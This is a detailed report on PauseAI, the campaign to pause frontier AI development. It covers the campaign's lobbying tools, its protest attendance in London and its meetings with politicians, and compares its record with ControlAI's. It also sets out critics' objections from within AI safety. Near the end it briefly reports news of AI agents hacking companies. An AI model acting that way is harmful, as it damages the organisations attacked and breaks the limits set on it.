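# PauseAI's lobbying and protests on AI extinction risk, and how they have been received

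## What is PauseAI, and how do its lobbying and protests work?

PauseAI is an international campaign that asks governments to halt the development of more powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's main reason for seeking a halt is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. Many of its supporters also use the term existential risk, which includes other permanent catastrophes. Its volunteers hold protests, write to politicians and meet with them, and they openly tell them that they are worried about extinction.

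Two months before PauseAI was founded, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but the labs did not stop. Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, and thought that AI safety research was falling behind research on making AI capable. He put his job as head of a software firm on hold and started PauseAI with a Discord server (an online chat group) and weekly calls.

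### The demand

The pause has no fixed length. PauseAI proposes an international AI safety agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would allow the training of a general AI system only if its developers could guarantee its safety, and would allow its release only if it had no dangerous capabilities. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes say the eventual goal is a binding treaty with a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems, a means of verifying it and a standing body to enforce it. They reject a pause by one country alone. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, at least until somebody knows how to keep it under control.

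Under PauseAI UK's version of the proposal, the agency decides when more powerful systems can go ahead, and any sufficiently large group of countries can veto the deployment of a superhuman one. The veto would give countries that expect to miss out on the benefits something to bargain with. PauseAI UK thinks enforcement is feasible because so few companies make advanced AI chips. It leaves the drafting of treaty text to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California.

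Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. They chose it because they think a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. PauseAI's chapters also ask for smaller measures. PauseAI UK, for example, has started a campaign for a British law on AI liability, which it considers the most useful legislation the country could realistically pass in the short term.

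### Organisation and money

PauseAI Global coordinates the campaign internationally and gives new national groups their first funding. Until late 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people steered it, though a different subset attended each meeting. A small paid executive team took over in December 2025 under Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two years unpaid, mostly building the French group. Meindertsma now sits on the board.

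The national groups, or chapters, belong to a federation. Each adopts a common mission statement, set of values, messaging guidance and code of conduct, and decides almost everything else for itself. Each also signs a brand licence, which PauseAI Global can revoke. Fournes and da Rui want this power because they expect fast growth to bring in people with other aims, and a chapter that departed from the shared message could lose the name. Global also intends to own the chapters' web domains and social media channels, but had not finished arranging this by mid-2026. Chapters are becoming separate legal entities that raise their own money. The French chapter has gone furthest, with over a hundred paying members and its own employees.

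PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded and leads, is legally and operationally separate from the rest of PauseAI and collaborates with the chapters only informally. Some of the sharpest disputes about "PauseAI" concern only PauseAI US.

Da Rui and Fournes put the federation's total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000, or less than $200,000 a year, for a presence in more than fifteen countries. Their essay is an appeal for funds, so it may overstate the federation's reach. They asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and about $3.5 million to expand in every area, and warned that the existing money would last only until October 2026.

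The campaign continued after October. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that Pause IA, the French chapter, had called a march for 14 November from the US embassy in Paris to the Chinese one to demand a treaty. PauseAI UK marched in London a week later. But the marches are weak evidence about PauseAI Global's finances, since a chapter with its own income could march even if Global had not found a new funder.

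### Why a politician who agrees may still do nothing

The campaign's theory of change starts from an imagined meeting. An expert from ControlAI, an organisation that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk, makes an excellent case to a member of the European Parliament. The politician more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital, set her against an industry that her own government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait. Her voters write to her about other things, and she assumes they would write about this if it really mattered.

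Now suppose that for six months before the meeting she has seen steady signs that many of her voters care about AI risk and will remember it at the next election. The expert's argument is the same, but she now has the political support to act on it. PauseAI wants to supply those voters. It calls them a constituency, meaning people organised around an issue whom a politician can see, count and expect to vote on it.

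Fournes also makes a point about reputation, drawn from an earlier job in quantitative finance. A fund manager who loses money keeps the clients if everyone else lost money that year, but not if the manager was the only one. A politician who warns of extinction early and turns out to be wrong is like the manager who loses alone, and a visible crowd of respectable people with the same worry makes her less isolated.

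A treaty needs more than a constituency in one country, and da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for one. The public mandate has to be visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing. Elites have to agree broadly that pausing is the responsible course. Several major powers need enough political will to make refusal unattractive. A technical and legal framework has to be ready. Finally, somebody has to be able to turn a sudden event, such as an AI disaster, into political action before attention fades. PauseAI Global claims to work on the mandate, the political will and the readiness for a sudden event, and leaves the other two mainly to experts and policy organisations.

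The best direct evidence the theory's proponents offer is one conversation. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference they held there in February 2026 but asked for more public support. This fits the theory, though asking for more public support can also be a polite way to decline. The proponents concede that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong constituency behind them. They respond that the incentives to continue with AI are so much stronger that a counterweight is necessary this time. This is plausible, but they base it on the size of the obstacle rather than on a case where a constituency overcame a similar one.

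PauseAI UK is still far from the future it has described, in which 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby as insistently as the American sugar industry. In spring 2026 its director, Joseph Miller, counted about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who reliably turned up when asked. That was about one reliable volunteer for every six or seven of the 650 seats in the House of Commons.

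### How a volunteer lobbies

Meindertsma has said that "invisible volunteer lobbying" produced most of PauseAI's results, although people always talk about the protests. He says he spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting. In his view, the protests help by attracting volunteers, some of whom become lobbyists, and by making PauseAI's name recognisable, which suggests that a larger group stands behind the person asking for a meeting. He bases this on his own experience and does not count the results of lobbying and protests separately. Present leaders da Rui and Fournes, however, say that briefing politicians directly is not the core of PauseAI's role.

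Newcomers need no qualifications to lobby for PauseAI. Its *Tips for effective lobbying* tells volunteers to look for a "champion", someone in power who could promote a pause in their country, and to work out what that politician wants, whether she avoids controversy and whose advice she trusts. The volunteer then writes to her using a web tool called the Email Builder. The email should be good, but volunteers are advised not to spend months perfecting it. They can also use an open letter with prominent signatories, though this risks putting a government on the defensive.

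The guide tells volunteers to say in the meeting, without softening it, that this is an emergency, that the risk is existential, and that the government should work towards a treaty to pause training. Afterwards the volunteer sends regular updates, tries to become the politician's source of information on AI, and asks for introductions to others. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher who had no political connections, started writing to politicians in early 2025 and reports that direct contact works, though far too slowly.

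Activoice, a newer tool, takes supporters much less effort. They can send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute, and each chapter keeps its own list of targets. Da Rui and Fournes say that the emails show supporters' numbers and commitment, and that persuading representatives is the briefers' job. But an email that takes under a minute shows less commitment than one that takes an evening.

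PauseAI Global's first federation-wide campaign concerned the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and collected thousands of petition signatures. The organisers fairly describe it as a successful test of their infrastructure. They report what supporters sent but not how representatives responded. They had no way to track participation before they adopted Activoice, so participation can't be compared with earlier campaigns.

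### The protests

Da Rui and Fournes describe protests as a way to signal how large and serious the constituency is. On that view, attendance matters a good deal, but only a handful of people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes Miller on the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office the same year: "There were just the two of us."

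PauseAI's protests spread to more places before they drew larger crowds. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced gatherings at seven locations in six countries for 21 October 2023. The next protest, which *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety 6* (2023) advertised for 1 November, was at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding the first international AI Safety Summit. On 13 May 2024, before the following summit in Seoul, groups protested in thirteen countries. In June 2025 PauseAI returned to Google DeepMind in London, around the time of a training conference that had brought about 60 volunteers from around the world to the city. More than 100 people signed up for that protest and, by one outside estimate, about 75 came.

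A much larger march took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with harm that AI is already doing or may soon do. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes Fournes telling the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

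Estimates of that march's size vary widely. Pull the Plug put it at 500, and a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Miller calls the figure of 300 highly uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd from any one spot on the route.

About 1,000 people marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November 2026, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same number and adds that PauseAI called the rally its largest. The date and rough size are probably right, but the sources are weak. CiudadCCS is a city newspaper in Caracas, Mills writes for a small AI news site, and neither says who counted the crowd. Pull the Plug held its own march with Extinction Rebellion two weeks later,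 so the November crowd was more clearly PauseAI's than the February one had been.

### Does attendance double every seven months?

After the February march Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling approximately every seven months. A commenter objected that Pull the Plug had brought about half of the marchers, which left about 150 who had come for a pause. The commenter read the series as roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, and did not see a clear exponential in it. (The 40 is hard to square with the same commenter's estimate of 75 for June 2025.)

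Miller said the number of people doubled about every seven months, which is right if the number grew from 20 in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026. If the final count was 150, the number doubled about every nine months.

Miller accepted most of the criticism and said that nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. He still thought 150 was too low, since PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people had come for both. He said turnout was poor in February 2025 because he had been busy and had put far less work into that protest. That dip contradicts his claim in the press release a year later that "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last". If turnout depends heavily on the organisers' effort, its growth across the series partly reflects how hard they worked.

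The reported crowd of 1,000 in November 2026 was larger than the claimed growth rate would produce. At that rate, a crowd grows by a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.4, in nine months, so 300 people would become about 730 and 150 would become about 365. If the reported figure is accurate, attendance doubled every five months or so from the higher starting figure, or a little more than every three months from the lower.

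So growth has been at least as fast as Miller claimed, but probably not steady. Sign-ups surged between the two marches, in September 2026, after alarming news about AI, and Miller told Foot that everything had "completely changed" within a week. A single count taken after that surge is not enough to predict whether the next doubling will take five months or two years.

The rate matters because in PauseAI UK's most ambitious scenario, a million people march through Westminster after an AI catastrophe and the prime minister then opens treaty negotiations. The commenter extended the seven-month trend to early 2029 and got about 10,000 marchers, so the catastrophe would have to bring out the rest. The commenter put the chance of the scenario at about 0.5%, based on a 50% chance that the trend holds, a 10% chance of a large enough catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller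 replied that the last two figures are not independent, because a government would be fairly likely to respond once such a catastrophe had happened, and put the chance of the catastrophe itself at 30%.

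## How have politicians responded?

Most of the responses that PauseAI reports are meetings, which take half an hour and commit a politician to little. Agreeing in private also carries little risk unless somebody repeats it. Dozens of politicians have gone on the record by signing or saying something in public, mostly in support of demands weaker than a pause. Changing a law or a government's policy is harder, because it takes time, support from colleagues and usually a fight with somebody, and no government has adopted a pause.

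### Meetings and private agreement

Nearly all the counts of meetings come from the campaigners themselves. According to da Rui and Fournes, the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag on existential risk. They also report that eight members of the European Parliament attended PauseAI's conference at the Parliament in February 2026, co-hosted by one member, Ondřej Kolář. Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote, and the panellists came from four political families. This is a respectable programme for a federation with so little money, but eight is a small share of the Parliament's 720 members, and it may include the host and the politicians who spoke.

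In October 2025, PauseAI UK held a screening in the British Parliament of a documentary about a failed Californian AI safety bill. The group wrote that the screening had helped to inform MPs and peers about legislation. When a commenter asked how many had come, Miller said he believed two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staffers had attended.

PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers, though many were probably with staff, and says it prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. In April 2026 the organisation brought volunteers to Washington and arranged meetings for at least sixty people. One participant, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several of these meetings in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. The only member of Congress it mentions is Veronica Escobar of Texas, who was reportedly held up by a vote and stopped by briefly to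 say hello.

The volunteers asked each office to support a treaty halting frontier AI development and to speak publicly about extinction risk. As a more moderate option, they could bring up the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that had stalled in committee. The participant thought the meetings had made some progress but added that staffers are hard to read because their job is to be friendly.

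Connor Leahy, a guest speaker at an event for volunteers, told them that a staffer had asked him, "are you the idiots who want China to win?" Leahy replied that a pause by one country would be dumb and that the US should negotiate as it did in the Cold War, to which the staffer reportedly said "huh". PauseAI US's lobbyist in Washington, who had spoken to 16 congressional offices by late 2024, found that many had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI. The offices were more receptive than one might expect, and occasionally open to a pause.

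In Australia, volunteers have found it fairly easy to get meetings. David Gould, a maths teacher who finds that direct contact works, originally gave a pause treaty about a 15% chance. He has raised his estimate after recent events, but it is still well below 50%.

Another founder of the Australian chapter spent about six hours on a first email and got a meeting with a politician's staffer. The staffer said that frontier AI was not the MP's responsibility and that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found the second claim hard to believe, given how worried Australians appear in surveys, but later concluded that worried people often don't write. If the staffer was right, the office had not received the messages that PauseAI wants voters to send. Those messages might not have changed anything, though, since the staffer had also said the issue was outside the MP's role.

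Private agreement is harder to check than a meeting because usually only the campaigner reports it. Bricmont's is the clearest case. Da Rui and Fournes report that she asked for more public support, but their summary says that an MEP, presumably Bricmont, "could not act without public support". If she only asked for support, she may already have been willing to do something, whereas if she could not act without it, she was waiting for the campaign to grow. They do not report anything she did afterwards that would show which was true.

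### Signatures and speeches

PauseAI UK collected its largest set of signatures for an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 lawmakers had signed when the letter came out on 29 August 2025, and PauseAI UK later counted 63. The signatories accused the company of breaking its safety commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without details of safety testing. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner in the House of Lords. When PauseAI UK shared TIME's report, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, it noted that its members had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign, which makes the letter a fairly good example of volunteer lobbying with a public result.

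The letter to Google DeepMind asked for much less than a pause. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the signatories wanted the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a timeline for its safety evaluations. A politician who opposes a pause could sign the letter, because it only asked the company to keep promises it made in 2024.

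PauseAI hints that the letter also changed Google's behavior. TIME was the first to establish that Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, since the timing fits and public embarrassment is a plausible motive, but the sequence alone is weak evidence. It compares only one model before the letter with one after it, and Google may have had other reasons to grant access. Gemini 3 Pro was a new generation of model, and officials may have pressed for access privately. PauseAI offers no statement from Google or the institute that connects the early access to the letter.

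Several signatories later spoke in a debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. It took place on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs debate topics without voting on them. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked Miller and his colleague Jonathan Bostock by name and encouraged all MPs to read PauseAI's briefing (Hansard text on Parallel Parliament, 2025). His speech is one of the few public acknowledgements of the campaign's help by someone outside it.

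Mohamed warned that advanced AI might "cause the end of our species". He also spent much of his speech on scams, job losses, the effects of chatbots on mental health and the energy that data centres use. He ended by asking for an AI bill, and perhaps a dedicated select committee, and did not ask for a pause. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP who spoke next, was worried that nobody fully understands the models, but said one need not be a "catastrophist" to worry. She spent most of her speech on gender bias.

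Miller believed that three MPs had used PauseAI UK's speech notes: Mohamed, Ben Lake and Shockat Adam. He said the debate had helped most with Mohamed, who later asked for PauseAI UK's input on questions to ministers and tabled one of its proposed amendments to a cyber security bill.

A few politicians elsewhere have suggested measures closer to a pause. At the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, suggested extending the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. Da Rui and Fournes write that he wanted to move it towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. PauseAI UK gives a milder account, in which he argued that the code could cover internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its systems. Rules on internal deployment would govern models a company already has, while restrictions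 on development could stop it from training the next one. Benifei may have said both. Da Rui and Fournes also credit the conference with leading him to the idea, but he had worked on the Act for years and may well have had it already.

Of the statements politicians have signed, the closest to PauseAI's own demand is the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. PauseAI Australia credits its volunteers' emails, and a question at a town hall meeting, with prompting five Australian politicians to sign it. The chapter also reports that Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, said yes at a book event when asked whether researchers' predictions of existential risk meant that AI development should have red lines. His answer was public, but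 it commits him to very little.

### How ControlAI's results compare

ControlAI is the best comparison because it tracks more closely what politicians do after a briefing. In Britain, its staff ask politicians to sign a short statement. The first 60 or so meetings produced about 20 signatures. On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 after sixteen months, in May 2026. Of these signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed.

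García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs had predicted nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". At times she believed them. The prediction was wrong, which supports PauseAI's view that campaigners can mention extinction and still make progress.

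The statement's wording makes it easier to sign than it sounds. It attributes the view that extinction risk is a global priority to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads. The signatories themselves say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should deliver on its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. Asking a government to keep its promise commits them to much less than asking for a pause would. Some politicians later went further. García Martínez reports that MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence in December 2025, and that the House of Lords debated an international moratorium the next month.

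She found the first ten or so supporters the hardest to win. The number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which it grew faster because supporters introduced their colleagues and meetings became easier to get. This fits Fournes's point that politicians do not want to be wrong alone. But it was largely other politicians who reassured them, whereas PauseAI is trying to reassure them with support from voters.

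ControlAI's figures are less encouraging for emails from voters. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author estimate led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is at most about one signature per thousand emails, compared with roughly one for every two meetings with an uncommitted politician. But emails take far less effort than meetings, and García Martínez thinks they made the problem more salient to MPs, so they may have contributed to some of the signatures won through meetings.

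The 48.5% also can't be applied to Parliament as a whole, because a politician who accepts a meeting about superintelligence is probably more curious or sympathetic than one who ignores the invitation. ControlAI did not give a comparable group of politicians a milder briefing, so its results show that a campaign can talk about extinction and still get signatures, but not that doing so gets more of them.

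Both lgonza and the co-author also declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate of the nine British campaigns they compared. Among MPs alone, however, ControlAI recruited about 47 in sixteen months, while the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the EU, recruited 87 in about twelve. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders, a sympathetic press and an issue that voters already knew. ControlAI's result still looks impressive for such an unfamiliar subject, but less exceptional than the overall comparison suggests.

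ControlAI also mostly reaches backbenchers. lgonza and their co-author counted at least 530 meetings that ministers held with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Law and policy

Campaigners have got some of their proposals tabled in Parliament as amendments. Besides Mohamed's amendment, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled one in March 2026 that he had drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by May. A single MP can table an amendment, so these two show that the groups have allies but are little evidence of whether a majority would agree. According to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), ControlAI's work in Canada led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and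 superintelligence.

Claims that campaigning changed policy are harder to support. PauseAI US says that 500 of the calls it inspired were aimed at stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws. That is fewer than one call per member of Congress, so the calls were probably a small part of the opposition. PauseAI Australia lists one of its three main policy goals, a national AI Safety Institute, as achieved, but gives no evidence that the group influenced the decision to create it.

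The British government has acknowledged concern about the risk but has mostly not changed its position. During the December debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, said that the technology secretary had promised legislation where it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied for the government. He has also said, in a remark quoted by the House of Lords Library, that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts".

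In January 2026 the government told the Lords that there was still debate about whether superintelligence is achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* reports that the government said the next month it would legislate where necessary, but carefully and without stifling innovation. In May, an MP asked Narayan what the government was doing to ensure responsible development. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that he cited the AI Security Institute, a larger industry for checking AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". Such regulation applies to organisations that use AI, such as banks or hospitals. It doesn't limit how powerful a system a developer may train, which is what PauseAI most wants to limit.

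Governments sometimes act without a constituency behind them. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay cited the US government's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which no visible group of voters had asked for. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without a constituency, but argued that if one administration imposes a ban overnight, the next can undo it just as quickly, and that a lasting international pause needs deeper support.

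In the most prominent British statement so far, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries on 30 November 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

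This overlaps with PauseAI's worry about losing control but falls far short of its demand for a pause. A country could agree to all four parts of the compact and still let its companies train more powerful systems, as long as people oversaw them, whereas a pause would stop the training. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so even the bill Mohamed asked for may not come soon.

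No known source credits campaigners with Burnham's announcement. PauseAI UK had marched to Downing Street nine days earlier, and ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by that February. The briefing shows that ControlAI had access, but not that it had influence. The march is unlikely to have caused the announcement, since a G20 initiative and a new Cabinet committee probably took more than nine days to prepare.

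## Why do some people in AI safety object to PauseAI's approach?

Some of PauseAI's harshest critics share its worry about extinction. They work in AI safety, fund it or regularly debate it, often on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent. Most of the objections come from forum comments, which tend to be short and seldom cite evidence.

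### Is a pause the right thing to ask for?

Marcus Abramovitch, who criticised PauseAI on the Forum in November 2024, thought a pause of any meaningful length was "incredibly unlikely". He preferred rules that would slow companies down while adding safeguards, such as registers of models and chips, tests for dangerous capabilities, and security standards to prevent the theft of models. One commenter replied that none of these matter without at least a pause when a model crosses a red line. That seems right about tests, which do little if a company can carry on after failing one, but preventing theft is useful whether or not anybody pauses.

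Fournes, of PauseAI Global, replies that a movement needs one clear demand. Fournes also says that its real product is a large constituency that understands catastrophic risk, which would help to secure red lines, an international agency or any other serious safety law. The campaign's record is some evidence for this, since most of the politicians it has won over backed something weaker than a pause. But ControlAI won similar support mainly by briefing politicians, so a movement organised around a pause may not be necessary for the weaker measures.

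Another critic thought that asking for a pause uses up political capital, because opponents can quote the demand to discredit a modest request for reporting and transparency. One reply was that it uses up little of it if campaigners admit that a pause is not yet politically viable, and that hiding the idea makes every intermediate proposal look more extreme. The fight over SB 1047, the failed Californian safety bill, suggests that moderate proposals have limited protection from such attacks. The bill would not have paused anything, yet the same critic recalled "tons of lying" by its opponents.

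Some people in AI safety think a pause could make things worse. One argued that it would probably bind only private companies, so secret military projects would overtake them within about three years. Someone replied that secrecy would slow research enormously, because each breakthrough builds on earlier ones that an isolated team would not hear about. The underlying disagreement is about whether inspectors could detect secret training.

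A potential donor objected that the federation has no chapter in the United States or China, where companies develop the most advanced AI. The donor guessed that work on American policymakers was about three times as likely to lead to a treaty as work on Australian ones, but had no evidence for the number. Gould, of PauseAI Australia, replied that Australia has good relations with Washington and trades heavily with China, and that Australians cannot lobby Congress as constituents. His reply gives Australians a good reason to volunteer at home, but it is a weaker reason for a donor who could fund work anywhere to choose Australia.

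Abramovitch also thought that PauseAI's premise makes sense only if extinction is extremely likely. Supporters replied that nobody would accept even a 1% chance of mass death from any other industry. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). An estimate like that does not prove that a pause is justified, because a pause has drawbacks and might fail, but a person need not be nearly certain of extinction to think the risk justifies one.

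### Does PauseAI damage its own credibility?

1a3orn, a LessWrong user, suggested in March 2025 that people who want a pause might avoid PauseAI because of its website. The site proposed requiring government approval to train models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also proposed banning the training of any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, unless its developers could guarantee safety. 1a3orn could personally train a billion-parameter model, and plenty of models had already passed 86% without causing harm.

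These thresholds are out of date. The exam score matched the frontier in 2023, when GPT-4 scored about 86%, but much cheaper models now exceed it. A sympathetic commenter thought the website was probably outdated and read the proposal as keeping current AI and regulating anything stronger. PauseAI's leaders now describe the demand in roughly those terms, without tying it to an exam score. That largely answers the complaint about harmless models, but it doesn't specify where the proposed international agency would set the threshold.

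1a3orn also thought PauseAI's page on risks looked like a list of every bad thing its writers could find about AI, some of it exaggerated. The sympathetic commenter thought the page was meant to use familiar dangers to get the public thinking about extinction, and did not consider mixing the two careless about truth. This part of the objection is hard to assess because 1a3orn did not identify any false claim on the page.

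Michael Dickens, who has reviewed research on protests, replied that PauseAI US did not seem to do what 1a3orn described. He added that many observational studies and about four natural experiments link nonviolent protests to the policies or votes that protesters wanted. If protests backfired over something as minor as a few hard-to-defend claims on a website, he would expect the research to show it.

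Natural experiments on protest often use rain, which keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to how popular the cause is. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies in April 2009 with places that stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies and gave Republicans more votes in 2010. Omar Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, and found that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans.

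These experiments mainly measured votes after large waves of protest on subjects that Americans already knew about. They are decent evidence that protests can work and that violence can backfire. They are much weaker evidence on whether fifty people talking about extinction outside an office will persuade anybody, and they don't address whether safety researchers will want to join them. 1a3orn similarly responded that people may stay away out of a commitment to accuracy or plain distaste, whatever the effect on voters. Even a supporter of PauseAI US admitted to feeling "kind of silly" about it, because protests feel low status next to research.

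A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks PauseAI is well worth funding but suggested that its low reputation might be the most important criticism of it. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. When a related comparison was made with ControlAI, Fournes pointed out that ControlAI's budget is about ten times as large as PauseAI's. Despite PauseAI's reputation, the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

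### Do small protests help?

Abramovitch called PauseAI's protests "juvenile stunts" and said protesters had called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil. When somebody asked for evidence, he linked a video of protesters chanting that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are "reckless", and conceded that he might have misremembered. He still thought such chants made the cause look ridiculous to undecided onlookers. Another commenter found the chants tame for a protest.

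One insider argued that amateurs make the work of AI policy professionals harder, like an amateur who runs onto the pitch during a professional football match. A supporter of a pause replied that the professionals were not even trying to score. The response was "That's just completely false. Sorry I can't say more." If insiders are making important gains in private, outsiders cannot weigh those gains against the harm that protests supposedly do.

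Matrice, a Forum commenter, accused PauseAI of a "cargo cult" approach, copying the outward form of the climate movement without what made it work. Climate protesters had a scientific consensus behind them, whereas AI researchers disagree widely about extinction, so Matrice compared PauseAI's protests to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. Defenders thought the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate, were a fairer comparison, and argued that activism helps produce a consensus. Matrice's example of a counterproductive protest, a blockade of an AI company's office, fits Stop AI better than PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law.

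An organiser of the San Francisco protests has argued that small protests are the only way to get big ones and that the fear of backfire is "baseless". When a critic asked for evidence, the organiser admitted that no good dataset exists but remained confident. Neither side offered much evidence. Another critic recalled protests against a US internet copyright bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart that were large almost from the start, and thought a protest movement that goes many months without growing is unlikely to start growing later. But someone pointed out that the Stuttgart protests drew on decades of environmental organising. They added that the Fukushima nuclear accident set off mass protests in Germany, which already had a strong movement, but almost none in some other countries.

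The London protests fit the Fukushima example better than either side's general rule. Turnout was flat between late 2023 and mid-2024 but grew later, so a slow start did not prevent growth. The largest crowd came after a burst of alarming news, however, so the earlier protests may have mattered mainly because they left an organisation in place to make use of that news.

### Working through the 0.5% estimate

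Even a growing movement might achieve nothing. The commenter who put PauseAI UK's million-person march at 0.5% multiplied the chances that attendance keeps doubling, that a large enough catastrophe happens and that the government responds:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Multiplying the chances works only if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. On that reading, Miller's objection raises the last figure, though he gave no number for it. Using 50% for the government's response and Miller's own 30% for the catastrophe gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%, which is fifteen times the commenter's estimate.

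News from autumn 2026 is relevant to all three numbers. CiudadCCS reported a November crowd that was ahead of the seven-month trend, but even certainty that the trend will hold would only double the estimate. On the second number, Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and insiders' warnings of extinction. Yet the November march was only about three times as large as February's, so a scare on the scale of September's is much too small for the scenario, which needs a catastrophe that multiplies the crowd by a hundred.

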